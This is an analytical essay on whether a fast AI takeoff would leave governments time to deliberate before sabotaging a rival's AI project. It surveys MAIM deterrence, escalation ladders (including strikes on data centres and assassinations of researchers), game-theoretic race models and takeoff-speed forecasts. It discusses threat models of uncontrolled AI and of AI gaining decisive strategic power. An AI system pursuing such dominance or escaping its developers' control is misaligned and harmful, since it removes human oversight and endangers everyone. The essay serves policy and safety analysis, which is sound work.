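# Whether a fast AI takeoff leaves time to deliberate before sabotaging a rival's AI project

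## What is the argument about?

An intelligence service might report, on thin evidence, that a rival country may have let artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over its AI research and design their own successors without human researchers. If the report is right, the rival may soon have a technology that nobody else can match. Leaders could order sabotage at once, or they could first check the evidence, hold a vote, or demand that the rival let inspectors in. No government has publicly faced this decision, but since 2025 strategists have argued about how it would go, mostly with the United States and China in mind.

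Much of the disagreement is about time. If an AI takeoff can happen within days or weeks, a state that stops to check may lose its chance to sabotage a rival's project. If takeoff takes months or years and outsiders can see it happening, the state has time for checks that could prevent a war over a mistake.

### Recursion and takeoff

The feared end point is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that set off most of this debate, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think the most likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers, and each generation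 designs the next. Research by humans who rely on AI assistants, however heavily, does not count as a recursion.

In practice, it is hard to tell when a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development has begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. An intelligence service would therefore have to tell whether a laboratory uses AI for most of its research or all of it.

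Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a fast takeoff with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. On a naive count, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. They then assume, without deriving it from that figure, that AI progress as a whole would be only ten times faster. Even that would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If a state paused for three months to deliberate, its rival would make as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old rate.

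Takeoff is the period from the start of a recursion to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts days or weeks. A tenfold speed-up does not by itself amount to a fast takeoff. If superintelligence would take ten years at the old rate, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to one year, and cutting it to two weeks would require a speed-up of about 260 times. Nobody knows how long superintelligence would actually take at the old rate, and the speed-up could grow as each generation of AI improves on the last. This is partly why estimates of a takeoff's length range from days to years.

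### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other states have two reasons to fear a rival's AI project. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of its AI, it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds hidden nuclear submarines, or missile defences good enough to cancel another country's nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival.

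Even a sincere promise of peaceful intentions addresses only the first of these dangers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore expect a recursion to alarm even the allies of the state that starts it.

From this, the original paper derives Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Sabotage here means any effort to disrupt a rival's AI project, from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is about to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja often speak of preemption, but they mostly describe prevention, since the trigger is a coming shift in power, whether or not an assault is imminent.

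The acts form an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mild to severe that lets each side read how far the other has gone. The example in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs:

1. Espionage against a developer's workplace messages, its staff's devices and its buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), quietly degrading a training run, or making chips fail more often.
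3. Overt sabotage, such as deleting code or launching open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that feed them.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, meaning large attacks on many data centres or threats against things unrelated to AI.

The authors think strikes are likely unnecessary because the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would be enough. But in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they regard as dangerously unstable. There is also no agreed top rung. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the literature on deterring artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney's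 ladder includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States, though Delaney thinks each step up is much less likely than the one below it.

David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, describes two uses of an escalation ladder in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker who is unsure whether mild measures will work find out by trying them. Both uses take time, because the target needs time to respond and the attacker needs time to see what the last act achieved. A state in a great hurry would have to skip some steps.

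Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation because they think it already exists, without a treaty. One undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the office chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The big data centres stand above ground, where nothing can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Any state that seeks dominance should therefore expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished.

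That is a good argument that states *could* sabotage each other's projects, as long as the data centres stay exposed, but it is weaker evidence that they would. Abecassis asks why, if the logic already holds, there are no visible threats or acts of sabotage today beyond export controls on chips. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. However, they think a rival's evident intelligence explosion would make war more likely.

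Delaney is doubtful and gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act forcefully enough to delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance of all three. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show how an outcome can be far from the default even when each step leading to it is plausible.

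### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterwards. MAD deters by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables its rival's project before that project yields superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, considers the difference a serious fault. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because Cold War peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM makes striking first the rule.

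A state whose weapons would survive a first strike can, in principle, deliberate until after the warheads have landed and still carry out its threat. Under MAIM, a state that waits until it is certain about a rival's superintelligence may no longer have any means of threatening that rival.

The trigger for sabotage is also harder to recognise than the trigger for nuclear retaliation. A red line is a stated threshold that is supposed to bring a response when crossed, and a nuclear launch is about as clear as one gets. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI, where a country can advance in small steps, none of which looks like the moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. Their example is that no rival has tested exactly how destructive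 a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

A vague red line seems useful for deterrence because it can make a rival cautious. But it doesn't help leaders who must judge from an intelligence report whether the rival has crossed it.

They can raise a false alarm by seeing a takeoff that isn't happening, or miss a warning by failing to see one that is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in which American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. If the United States sabotaged the project on that evidence, it could face retaliation even though the project threatened no one.

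### Time to sabotage and time to deliberate

A deliberative brake is a required step before sabotage, and its purpose is to catch errors of this sort. It can take four forms:

- **Delay.** A fixed number of hours or days must pass between the proposal to sabotage and the order, so that new information can come in.
- **Vote.** A cabinet, a legislature or a group of allies must approve.
- **Independent review.** Analysts who had no part in the original report test it against other explanations.
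- **Inspection demand.** The state asks its rival to show what a facility is doing before it decides.

A government can impose a delay, a vote or a review on itself, but an inspection requires the rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would provide the leverage to get inspections. They do not require any of these four steps before sabotage.

Whether there is time to deliberate before sabotaging a rival's AI project depends on the usable window, the time from the first detectable sign of a takeoff to the point at which sabotage could no longer stop it. A rival can shorten this window without shortening the takeoff, either by concealing the early months of recursive self-improvement or by spreading copies of its AI beyond the reach of attack before it reaches superintelligence. Sabotage alone is possible if it can take effect within the window. Deliberating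 first is possible only if the window is long enough for both deliberation and sabotage.

On the whole, advocates of sabotage say that there is time to deliberate, while their critics say that time is short. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at "months to years", which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Their argument depends on this, because the threat of sabotage would not deter anyone if the sabotage would come too late.

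Several critics question whether a rival would have time to respond. Abecassis reports that others find it plausible that recursive AI improvement would move too quickly for a rival to identify and answer it, and he thinks a red line drawn at that stage leaves little margin for error in any case. Arnold argues that progress could be so rapid that a breakthrough comes before anyone can reliably recognise it, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a fast takeoff in "minutes, hours, or days".

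Mazarr rejects MAIM for the opposite reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Delaney takes a middle position. If a takeoff is too fast, the rival does not see it coming, and if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. He thinks a takeoff of months to years probably gives the rival time to notice and respond.

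None of these claims settles whether a state could deliberate first. When Hendrycks and Khoja say there is time to disrupt a recursion, they mean that the window is long enough for sabotage. A government that spends weeks on a review and a vote needs the window to be long enough for those as well. The critics' point is also limited, because skipping the vote gains nothing if the window is too short even for sabotage.

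Requiring deliberation first makes a state miss its chance to sabotage a rival's project only when the window is long enough for sabotage but too short for both. If, hypothetically, sabotage takes ten days to work and deliberation takes 25, the state misses its chance when the window lasts at least ten days but less than 35. Preparing the sabotage in advance would lower both ends of that range, while faster deliberation would lower only the upper end.

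## Why might a state decide it cannot afford to wait?

The argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project without further checks has three steps:

1. The rival is about to become far more powerful.
2. The rival cannot bind itself not to exploit that power.
3. Sabotage will be harder later, and eventually impossible.

If all three are true, a state that will have to act at some point should act now, while it can. The rival need not be hostile today, because the state fears what the rival could do once it is stronger. Political scientists have long used the same reasoning to explain preventive wars.

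### Why a peaceful bargain might fail

War is wasteful, so rational leaders should normally prefer dividing a disputed prize to fighting over it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. On average, the stronger state would end up with 70 and the weaker with 10. Any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both.

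Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states would fail to reach such a bargain. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but nothing would make one side keep it.

Both problems arise with AI. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running inside. It argues that the commitment problem is worse, because other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty but by definition could not constrain one with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay estimates a better than even chance that a state would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence.

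Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* how a coming shift in power can make a bargain collapse. The weaker side must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could gain by force. Once the weaker side has grown strong, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift is large and rapid enough. The rival foresees this and uses its power while it is still the stronger side.

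A two-year example with invented numbers shows why the size and speed of a shift in power matter. Two states divide something worth 100 a year. The state that is stronger now could fight and secure 80 a year, or 140 over two years after losing 20 to the war. If it keeps the peace, its rival will have superintelligence in the second year and leave it only 10. Even if the rival handed over everything in the first year, the peaceful total would be 110, so the stronger state fights. Both would do better with a deal that gave the stronger state 150 of the 200, but the rival would have no reason to hand over the second-year share once it had superintelligence.

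If the shift in power were smaller and left the declining state with 50 in the second year, its total from peace would be 150 and it would have no reason to fight. If the decline took twenty years, the rival would have to make up only a small amount in any one year and could do so. A fast takeoff is close to the worst case because the shift would be very large and very sudden.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It identifies two main obstacles. First, a promise has to remain binding after American power has grown enormously, when a penalty for breaking it that looks large today may seem trivial. Second, American intentions could change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones become more ambitious once domination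 is possible. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but that matters mainly if the government still needs other countries' cooperation.

A stronger commitment might be technical. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would want to restrict itself so much. A rival would also have to trust that the rule was there and that it worked. And no promise would make an uncontrolled AI safe, as MAIM's proponents stress.

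The last step in the argument is that sabotage gets harder with time. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross an important military threshold, and that nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Superintelligence could be another such threshold. A rival that crossed it might be able to defend its data centres, or run its AI in so many places that nobody could reach every copy.

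### Acting on uncertain evidence

The example so far assumes that the declining state knows what will happen. In practice it would have to rely on intelligence reports, and two models of ordinary weapons programmes show how that changes its choices.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to prevent. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, since acting only on proof would give other states a good reason to hide their work.

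An AI project is an investment of this sort, so the result is directly relevant to MAIM. The threat of sabotage should work well against a project that everyone can see, but less well against a hidden one. The threat also endangers states that have no hidden project but cannot prove it.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme with imperfect intelligence. Unless the two reach a deal, the observer waits to attack until the rival seems about to get the bomb. When the programme advances and when the observer finds out are both random, so some states acquire weapons by surprise, and some observers may start a preventive war by mistake.

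Even a state that is ready to sabotage a rival's AI project gains something by waiting, since the project may stall or turn out to be harmless. If sabotage will only work for a limited time, the state must act before that time runs out, but it does not have to act immediately. To use that time, however, it must know roughly how far the rival has got. In a fast takeoff, the rival's project could go from looking distant to being finished between one intelligence assessment and the next.

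Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers describes a frightened superpower with information suggesting that its rival is on the cusp of a breakthrough. It can wait for clearer information, or it can attack and risk retaliation. If the threat is real, waiting may let the rival dominate it permanently. Attacking over a false alarm would start a needless conflict, but the state may survive it, so it leans towards attack.

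Arnold does not endorse this reasoning and warns that overestimating a rival could also be an existential mistake. This is clearly true between nuclear powers. The comparison favours attack only if leaders believe they can keep the fighting limited, and they would have to judge that while already afraid.

Arnold also describes a spiral of preemption. Each side reasons that appearing close to superintelligence would provoke its rival to attack, so it had better attack first, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. This can happen even if neither side wants a war or is close to superintelligence. Powell finds that preemptive attacks and preventive wars share the same basic mechanism, in which a state fears that its bargaining position is about to collapse.

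However, the spiral can take hold only if going first brings a real advantage. A rival whose data centres were wrecked would still have its missiles and hackers, and could use them to wreck the attacker's data centres in return. If both sides expect that, neither has much to gain by moving first. The danger is greater if one round of sabotage could set the rival back long enough for the attacker to finish its own superintelligence, or if the attacker could also disable the rival's ability to retaliate.

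### What the game models assume

Several researchers have modeled this kind of pressure as formal games. Most of their models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. AGI requires less capability than superintelligence, although some of these researchers expect it to bring similarly overwhelming power.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2026) models two states racing to deploy AGI. The model does not cover sabotage. The leader bears a cost to deploy and wins a prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so its severity does not affect the decision.

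Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is safe, deployment costs 10, each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 20. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 220, because the leader also faces an expected loss of 100 from a catastrophe. For any prize between 20 and 220, each state rushes to deploy even though its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If each state would lose 400 instead, the range would run from 20 to 420, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either state from deploying.

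The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state holds back, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure. The state therefore faces the same danger whether it waits or deploys. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, or gave it time to make its AI safer, the risk of catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the comparison between waiting and deploying.

The shared danger also would not cancel out if a state could sabotage its rival. With the numbers above, following the leader means an expected loss of 100, so a state would prefer sabotage that kept AGI from being deployed at all, as long as its expected loss from the sabotage was below 100. Greater shared danger then makes sabotage more attractive, which is close to what MAIM's proponents believe.

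Tan also considers what would happen if each state could monitor the other reliably. Early in the race, monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush, because a state that knows its rival is far behind has time to work on safety. Near the end, it may increase that pressure. A state that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy its own unfinished AGI in self-defence, so better monitoring could lead to a reckless race as well as an attack.

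*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less bleak result. Two countries with the same information choose, once and simultaneously, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, representing dangers such as uncontrolled AI. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a chance x of developing AGI, where x is below one half.

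Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost, c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left side is 20. When c is below 20, both countries race even though both would prefer mutual caution, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 20, mutual caution is also stable, provided each country trusts the other to stick to it.

Shared danger therefore restrains states in Abraham and colleagues' model but not in Tan's. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet decided whether to race, so caution on both sides can still avoid the danger. Tan's states are already racing and treat their rival's progress as a given. A state that believed a takeoff had begun would be closer to the situation Tan describes.

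In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is generally easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady rewards of caution and the threat of later punishment then matter more. When AGI is close, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that cheats.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage as an explicit option. In its simplest game, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model also includes growing dangers to everyone, such as misuse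 or loss of control.

These games explain why two states that both want to avoid a disaster might still head towards one. They are less useful to a leader with an ambiguous intelligence report, because neither Tan's equations nor those of Abraham and colleagues include a state that is unsure whether its rival's project is dangerous and could find out by waiting.

### How much risk is a check worth?

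A simple calculation can put that uncertainty back. Suppose a state receives a report that its rival has begun a takeoff. It can sabotage the project at once, or it can delay while it checks. Four quantities matter:

- **p** is the probability that the threat is real.
- **L** is the loss to the state if the threat is real and nobody stops it.
- **W** is the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation.
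- **h** is the chance that a real threat passes beyond the reach of sabotage during the delay.

Assume to begin with that the check always reveals the truth and that sabotage in time always works. Immediate sabotage costs W whether or not the threat is real. Delay costs nothing if the report was a false alarm. If the threat is real, delay costs L when the window closes and W when it stays open, because the state then goes ahead with the sabotage. The average cost of delay is p(hL + (1 − h)W), and this is lower than W when

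h < W(1 − p) / (p(L − W)).

Suppose a real threat left unstopped does 100 units of harm (L) and sabotage does 20 (W). If the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real, it should wait as long as the chance of losing the window for sabotage is below 58%. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the threat is real, that limit falls to about 3%. If it thinks there is less than a 20% chance, it should not sabotage on the existing evidence, because sabotage would do more harm on average than waiting, even if waiting were certain to lose the window.

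Converting these limits into days requires an assumption about when the window will close. If it is equally likely to close on any of the next 300 days, a state that is 90% sure can spend about eight days checking, while one that is 30% sure can spend 175. If the range is 60 days instead, the figures fall to less than two days and 35 days. In both cases, the state that is 30% sure would have time for a 25-day deliberation, but the state that is 90% sure would not.

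The more certain officials feel, the less worthwhile a review seems, but their certainty may be the mistake. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports a probability of 30%, but alarmed officials read it as 90%. They would skip a review that was well worth having. This is a good reason to set up a deliberative brake before a crisis, when nobody yet has a particular report to believe.

The result also depends heavily on the stakes. If L is 1,000, as it might be for leaders who fear the end of their state, the limit for a state that is 30% sure drops from 58% to about 5%. If sabotage risks nuclear retaliation, so that W is 80 and L is 100, even a state that is 90% sure can accept a 44% chance of losing the window. If mistaken sabotage would do little harm, so that W is only 5, the state that is 30% sure can accept a risk of no more than 12%. States are therefore most tempted to skip the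 checks before covert acts at the bottom of the escalation ladder. A mistake there does less harm, but only if the rival does not escalate in response.

In practice, checks make errors, and sabotage may only set a project back. With L still at 100 and W at 20, the table shows the highest acceptable chance of losing the window under three sets of assumptions. In the third column, the check misses 10% of real threats and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. In the last column, the check is perfect again, but sabotage averts only half of the loss because the rival recovers.

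| Probability that the threat is real | Perfect check, fully effective sabotage | Check with 10% error rates | Sabotage averts half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 47% | No limit |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | 67% |
| 70% | 11% | Delay not worthwhile | 29% |
| 90% | 3% | Delay not worthwhile | 7% |

An unreliable check justifies less delay, and it can justify none for a state so confident that no result would change its decision. A state that started out 90% sure the threat was real would still put the chance at 50% after a reassuring result from this check. Sabotage becomes worthwhile at 20%, so the state would go ahead anyway.

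At 30%, the state has no reason to act on the existing evidence, because it would lose 20 through sabotage and avert an average loss of only 15. Waiting is more attractive if sabotage would only delay the rival, because the state then loses less by missing its chance. W is also higher if the state would have to repeat the sabotage every few months.

Nobody can measure these quantities for superintelligence, and the calculation ignores how the rival might behave while the state is checking. But it is useful for working out what each side of the debate would have to show. Someone who argues for immediate sabotage needs strong evidence that the threat is real and a serious chance that the window to act will close during the check. Arguing that losing would be terrible is not enough unless sabotage would also do little harm by comparison and be likely to work.

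### Why states might hold back anyway

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM is mainly about preventing a rival's monopoly. One plausible reason for the difference in likelihood is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect to win.

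Their revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These correspond fairly closely to the calculation above. The expected shift and the perceived inevitability of conflict determine how large L seems, the cost of preventive measures is W, and their effectiveness is how much of L they would avert.

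According to the report, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI at all. If they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as earlier technologies did, they will probably feel they have time to catch up.

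Besides their doubts about a war between nuclear powers, Rendall and colleagues say that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. But they do not think nuclear weapons rule out such a war. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and suggest that a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

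A secure nuclear deterrent may also give a state less to fear from waiting. Rendall and colleagues report a later argument by Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could protect a deterrent in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney similarly argues that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. If leaders believe this, a rival's superintelligence is a serious problem but perhaps not a fatal one, and they have less reason to attack on weak evidence. They would still have to worry about a superintelligence that its makers could not control.

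A state may also hope to catch up. Delaney thinks China might expect to follow closely behind the United States, particularly if takeoff is slow or if Chinese spies can keep stealing the weights of American models during takeoff. Even with stolen weights, though, China's shortage of computing power could prevent it from keeping up. Patell and Guest note that an adversary might doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The adversary might also expect the advantage to be temporary. Together, these doubts could reduce a state's fear enough to keep it from starting a war, even if no single doubt removed that fear.

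Delaney's estimate of about 25% is the chance that China sets American AI back by at least six months and the United States backs down. The chance that China causes such a setback, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42%, the product of Delaney's first two probabilities, 70% and 60%. That leaves about a 17% chance that China causes the setback and the United States refuses to yield, which is the path most likely to end in a wider war.

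These numbers are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war because the two cover different events. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage if they cause a long enough delay, and considers them much more likely than missile strikes. A state could therefore be quite likely to sabotage a rival but unlikely to start a war on purpose. Delaney also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

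Most reasons for restraint are strongest while superintelligence still looks speculative. Leaders can hope to catch up while the gap is small, and can dismiss the danger while nobody has seen it. Neither would be easy once a rival's intelligence explosion was evident. A government might therefore ignore the problem for years and become convinced only when it has little time left to check whether it is right before acting.

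## How long would an AI takeoff last?

How much time such a government would have left depends on how long a takeoff lasts. Hendrycks wrote in a social media post that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis responded in an April 2025 essay for MIRI, worrying that a recursion could outrun any response. Hendrycks and Khoja relied on projections of months to years in their reply. They described his worry as a takeoff of "days to weeks", but his essay gives no figure.

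Besides his objection about speed, Abecassis warns that the same AI that writes ordinary software one month might soon afterwards write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He calls this a short "breakout" distance, and it could leave too little time to deliberate even in a takeoff that lasts several months.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about most recent projections, but those projections come from a small group of researchers who share much of their evidence. The range from months to years is also very wide, and a government would have very different choices in a three-month takeoff than in a three-year one.

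### Why progress might speed up or fizzle out

Most of the estimates start from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

Forecasters summarise this contest with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware counts as one doubling of efficiency.

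Suppose r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before (2 to the power 1/1.5). But the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the work takes only 0.79 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings get quicker, and when it is below 1, they get slower. The table shows both cases, starting from a first doubling of three months.

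| Doubling | Time it takes if r = 1.5 | Time it takes if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Third | 1.9 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 1.2 months | 6.0 months |
| Tenth | 0.4 months | 14.3 months |
| All ten together | 13 months | 74 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 0.8, that takes more than six years. If r is 1.5, it takes 13 months, and under the formula software would become infinitely efficient at about 15 months. That is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the hardware can do.

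Even in the faster case, the whole process takes more than a year, but it speeds up along the way. The first five doublings take ten months and the next five take three. A rival that noticed the takeoff only after the fifth doubling would have missed most of the time available to deliberate.

A shortage of computing power could turn the first case into the second. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, often by training small models. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the hardware stays the same, each has half as much computing power to experiment with. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) represents this with a formula in which research depends on both labour and computing power, and r is proportional to the weight given to labour. Suppose r would be 1.5 if only labour mattered. If labour has just over half the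 weight and computing power has the rest, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only about 45%, and r falls to 0.8.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates that r, the returns to software research, is roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for fixed hardware. Progress would speed up only if r were above 1, so the shortage of computing power makes it uncertain whether there would be any acceleration.

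Eth and Davidson describe several ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Developers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as they have an answer. These suggestions are reasonable, but the historical data come from years when hardware was growing quickly, so they are weak evidence of how well research would go without that growth.

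Training time is a more direct obstacle to a takeoff of days or weeks, because the largest models can take months to train. If every generation of AI needed a two-month training run, a takeoff spanning several generations could not finish in weeks. But a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. The developer could also improve an existing model with better tools or a short round of extra training, instead of retraining it from scratch. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion without preventing it. A delay of a few months would matter a great deal to a rival that needs time to respond.

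### What the forecasts say

Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed public estimate of how long a takeoff would last. Their estimate starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is close to the start of an intelligence recursion. They hold the hardware fixed, choose a range for each uncertain quantity, and simulate many random combinations of values from those ranges.

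Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster software would improve once this new workforce started work. Research labour would rise 900-fold, but progress would speed up far less because experiments still need computing power. In a survey, five AI researchers gave overall estimates that correspond to about a tenfold speed-up in software, but their estimates for individual sources of speed-up add up to about 28-fold. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

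Their median for r is 1.2, and they reach it by a series of judgements:

- They start from 1.4, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to build more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3, and then to 1.7, because hardware would stop growing.
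- They lower it to 1.2 because the remaining improvements would be harder to find.

Omitting either upward adjustment would bring r below 1, so progress would slow from the start. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

They also allow for AI researchers getting in each other's way or repeating each other's work. With their median value for this effect, the series in the r = 1.5 example would converge after about 45 months rather than 15. But they expect a much faster start. They think software has recently doubled every three months by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up would shorten the first doubling to about 11 days.

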